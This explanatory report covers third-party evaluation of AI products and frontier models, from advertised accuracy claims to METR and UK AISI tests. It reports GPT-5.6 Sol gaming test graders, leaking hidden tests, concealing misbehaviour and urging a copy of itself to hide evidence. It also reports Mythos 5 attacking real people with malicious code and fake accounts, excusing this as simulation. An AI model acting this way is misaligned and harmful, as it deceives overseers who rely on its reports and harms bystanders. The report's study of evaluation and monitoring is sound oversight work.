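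Even so, the agreements give assessors far more than a few days with a finished model. They can see how a model was rewarded during training and what it did inside the company, which no test of the public product could show. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public records and staff moves OpenAI towards AAL-2, although separate studies of selected models and claims still cover much less than an audit of the whole company would.

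On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrowed pilot could still leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is especially hard to check, because a single attempt would make it false, and Apollo could not find one outside the agreed models and periods. If Apollo finds no attempts, it can conclude at most that they were absent or rare in the records it searched, and only if its search would have recognised them.

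## What outside tests have found and how companies responded

Apollo can examine only what OpenAI agrees to show it, but anyone with a subscription can usually test what a company advertises. In 2024 and 2025, a state attorney general, a federal agency and a group of academics each challenged companies' claims of very high reliability. The products have probably changed since, so the results now serve mainly as examples of how such claims go wrong.

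| Product | Advertised reliability | What outsiders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, software that summarises hospital records (2024) | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate"; no measured rate |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text |
| Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool (2024) | "Hallucination-free" linked citations | About 17% of answers false or wrongly sourced |

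### Advertised accuracy

At least four large Texas hospitals were using Pieces Technologies' software to summarise patients' condition and treatment for staff. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's stated rates of hallucination (falsehoods that a model states with confidence) were probably wrong and might have deceived the hospitals, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Paxton's announcement gave no measured rate, so readers can't tell how often the software hallucinated.

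To support its claim, Pieces would have needed someone to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, according to the rule of three. If a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, that would take 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for such a check. Paxton's office quoted the advertised rate without a unit, but if it was per summary, up to 54 of those could have contained a severe hallucination without contradicting the advertisement.

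The settlement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) notes that the company paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case did not settle whether the rate was accurate, so it is mainly useful as a precedent for asking a company to show how it arrived at a published failure rate.

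The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Workado had tuned its detector's model for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. A specification that stated the operating conditions would have made this mismatch obvious.

Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the detector did no better than a coin toss. Whether that's fair depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC's announcement describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, but its legal summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), refers only to AI-generated text. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be right about 76% of the time on an even mix of the two, which is much better than a coin toss but still far below 98%.

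The FTC has since made its order final. Workado can't make claims about how well its detection products work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. Each violation of the final order can cost Workado up to $53,088, so it has a stronger reason than Pieces to check its next performance figure before publishing it.

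The dispute over legal research tools was partly about what the advertisement meant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, first published in 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to several products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's research tool in about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, in about 43%. Allowing for chance in so small a sample, the true rate for Lexis+ AI could be anywhere from 12% to 23%.

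LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so an answer could be wrong without breaking the promise. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily have assumed it covered the whole answer.

Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, initially refused the researchers access to its main tool, so they tested another of its products. The company granted access after critics objected to the comparison. It also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on real customer questions. That could be compatible with the researchers' result, because they had based some of their questions on false premises to test whether the tools would detect them.

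### Answers about the news

Later outside tests have looked more at general chatbots than at specialised products. The largest on news is the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and were not chosen to be difficult.

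A group of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it credited a broadcaster with views the broadcaster hadn't expressed. They found at least one "significant" issue in 45% of answers. An issue was significant if it materially affected the answer, for example by misleading the reader about the facts.

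| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as those that got the news wrong. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, while problems with sourcing, such as a link to an article that didn't contain the claim, affected 31%. Without Gemini, the average for the other three assistants would have been about 34%.

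The grading may have been somewhat biased, because the journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how assistants use their articles. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have been too harsh on all four. Project teams checked every significant issue the journalists reported, which should have removed some unfair verdicts. The teams don't seem to have checked the other answers as thoroughly, so they were less likely to correct verdicts that were too lenient.

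The test conditions also differed from everyday use, so the sourcing results in particular may not apply to it. Each prompt began with a request to use a specific broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people include in their questions. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The 45% figure could be fairly precise even though the study used only 30 questions. Each question accounts for about 90 of the graded answers, and answers to the same question probably share faults. If their results had a correlation of 0.1, the study would provide about as much evidence as 273 unrelated answers, and the 95% interval around 45% would run from about 39% to 51%. The result would still depend on which questions were chosen. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about the trade war, but in only 9%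 of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run an earlier round alone, and the share of answers with significant issues in its own sample fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. Some of that fall may have come from easier questions. To coordinate the second round, the organisers had to choose questions further in advance, which left fewer of the fast-moving stories that assistants are known to struggle with. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5%, so the improvement didn't come from assistants declining hard questions.

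The figures are also out of date. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI has changed the model several times since. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that it was still citing the same figures at a United Nations event in July 2026. There seems to have been no full repeat of the study so far.

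#### Tests from 2026

The closest thing to an update is a test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. From mid-July 2026, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive topics. They did worse on facts that had recently changed and on rules that differ between the UK's four nations.

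TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. It also reports that several models, asked when England last won a major football trophy, correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. When asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year, Gemini subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August. Its arithmetic was correct, but the answer included an extra day.

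Full Fact repeated its questions daily, which revealed changes in the chatbots' answers that asking once could have missed. But it asked few questions, so its results are better evidence of how consistent the chatbots are than of how often they are wrong overall.

In a separate trial that began in February, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, including cases where chatbots mistook AI-generated pictures for real ones. Without the number of questions, this count can't be converted into an error rate, a limitation it shares with OpenAI's incident disclosures. The trial also focused on breaking news, where chatbots may find little reliable material. Some models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its articles, which suggests that missing information caused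 some of the errors.

These error rates don't show whether people would do better without a chatbot. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A chatbot could therefore make many mistakes and still be better than what its users relied on before, at least for questions of this kind.

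### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who give a model hours of programming work usually mark it automatically, and a capable model may find a way to get credit without doing the work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, this happened so often that METR could not settle on a result.

METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called the model's time horizon. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected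 answer.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. This is probably because the longest tasks most influence where the 50% point falls, and the model cheated on many of them. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so the model must have been caught cheating in every otherwise valid run of those tasks. Its success rate on them is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether METR counts cheating as failure or success.

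METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting a run as a failure because the model took a shortcut can make the model look weaker than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success treats finding an answer key as equivalent to many hours of engineering. The standard estimate could also be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat, so different prompts might have produced different figures.

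People can still choose how to count cheating based on what they need to decide. A retailer should count it as failure, since an agent that marks a refund as paid without paying it is worse than one that admits it can't. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has more reason to look at the higher estimates, because a model that will exploit any weakness in its surroundings might do so outside a test.

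METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but relying on them makes the conclusion less independent than if METR's own measurement had worked.

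#### Why visible misconduct reassured METR

METR mainly tested the model's capabilities, but it also noted undesirable behaviour that it observed itself or that OpenAI disclosed from internal incidents. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In one reported incident, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment. Monitoring that detects these might also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR gives some credit to OpenAI's practice of not training models on their reasoning text, which leaves the models less reason to disguise their intentions there.

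METR therefore accepts that it might become more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Neither a high nor a low count of incidents would then be good evidence of safety without an independent measure of how many the monitors miss. Catching a model that cheats openly is also only weak evidence that the same monitors would catch one that hides its cheating well. METR says that tests before release can't resolve this problem, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

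#### Why METR disclaimed formal oversight

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication because METR had seen confidential information. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was for protecting secrets. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

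But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on the confidential material. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since they have only the informal understanding to assure them that OpenAI would have let METR publish an alarming finding. The warning doesn't mean that METR doubts its own findings. METR still supports such arrangements as a way to work out how outside evaluation should be done before anyone adds formal rules.

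### The UK test of Mythos 5

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on several models affected people who had no part in it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and had not told them to stay off the internet.

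AISI ran the challenge 122 times. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

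About 8% of the runs went wrong, but that figure combines results from several models and applies only to a test designed to bring out hacking skills. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's view that the conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. According to The Record, AISI also accepted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", though it had not expected such severe conduct. It has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour and worked on monitoring its tests as they run.

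#### Whether the model thought the targets were real

Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it attacked because of that belief, the main fault is that it misunderstood its situation, and clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. The problem is more serious if it would have attacked anyway.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this for AISI by rebuilding the original test as a simulation and rerunning it. This let them vary the information the model had about its targets without putting anyone at risk, and question it separately about what the test allowed. Mythos 5 again argued, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

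AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This was the most informative change. If the model had attacked mainly because it mistook the target for part of the test, correcting that belief should have lowered the rate at least somewhat.

The model may not have believed the correction, since testers do tell models false things and the target in this case really was simulated. Its answers to direct questions are some evidence against this, because it often accepted that an attack would cause harm. That evidence isn't conclusive, as a model may answer questions about a situation differently from how it acts in one. The claim about simulation still looks more like an excuse than a cause, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions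 that it may be in a simulation.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning text might let an attack pass because the model has written a plausible justification for it. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but it was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could reflect better training or better recognition of tests, and the replays alone can't show how much each contributed.

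#### How Anthropic responded

In its first statement, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, discusses it alongside three other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In those three, an evaluation partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake, whereas internet access was deliberate in AISI's test.

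Anthropic later counted four incidents of the accidental kind and looked for more. It searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this search picked out. Anthropic reports that the review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful but limited check that the search could work, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Claude also would not have reviewed an incident that left no recognisable trace of internet access.

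The company assessed AISI's case separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A developer has little to gain from criticising its own product, so this verdict is more credible than a favourable one would have been. It is also more candid than blaming the missing safeguards, which would have been an easy defence. Customers can't learn from it how often a model with its safeguards on would do anything similar.

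### How often companies respond in public

Anthropic's response to AISI was unusually detailed. On 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of what companies generally do when outsiders find a problem. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

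The researchers narrowed the findings in these reports in stages.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about the most advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
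| Those with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, and neither would a frank analysis of what went wrong without an announced fix.

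It made sense to use the developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, because a company can hardly dismiss a finding as trivial if its own published policy treats that kind of risk as serious. The researchers still had to judge whether each response was proportionate, and other people might judge differently.

#### What a missing response proves

The 86% of findings recorded as having no response are those without a public, attributed fix. Companies may have ignored a much smaller share. A company might fix a jailbreak without announcing it, because describing the fix could help attackers get around it. It might also correct the problem in its next model and say only that the new model is safer.

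Some fixes became public because the evaluators mentioned them, as METR and Redwood Research did with the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring. Nobody knows how common unannounced fixes are. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings without announcing it, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings when the study appeared.

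The study can also err in the other direction. It would count an announced safeguard that doesn't work as a response, as long as it was specific and proportionate, so the 14% doesn't measure how many problems companies solved.

Even so, the result matters to anyone deciding how far to trust these companies, because a customer who can't see a fix can't tell whether the company made one. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways others can verify, and the figures clearly support that conclusion.

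Secrecy also seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. A company can say that it acted on a named evaluator's report without revealing how, and software companies have long credited outside researchers when they patch security flaws. AI companies that wanted recognition for fixing problems could easily do the same.

#### What governments did

The researchers also found few documented responses from governments. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The Pieces and Workado cases went further because each company had published a number that a consumer protection agency could call false. Most findings in the Belfer study concern hazards for which no company had promised a particular failure rate, so a similar complaint would have been hard to bring.

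Other industries don't leave the response to the company's discretion. When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing, saying whether the department will carry it out and, if not, why. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes. Under a rule like the one for transport, a company could still keep the details of a safeguard confidential, but it would have to tell outsiders whether it had acted.
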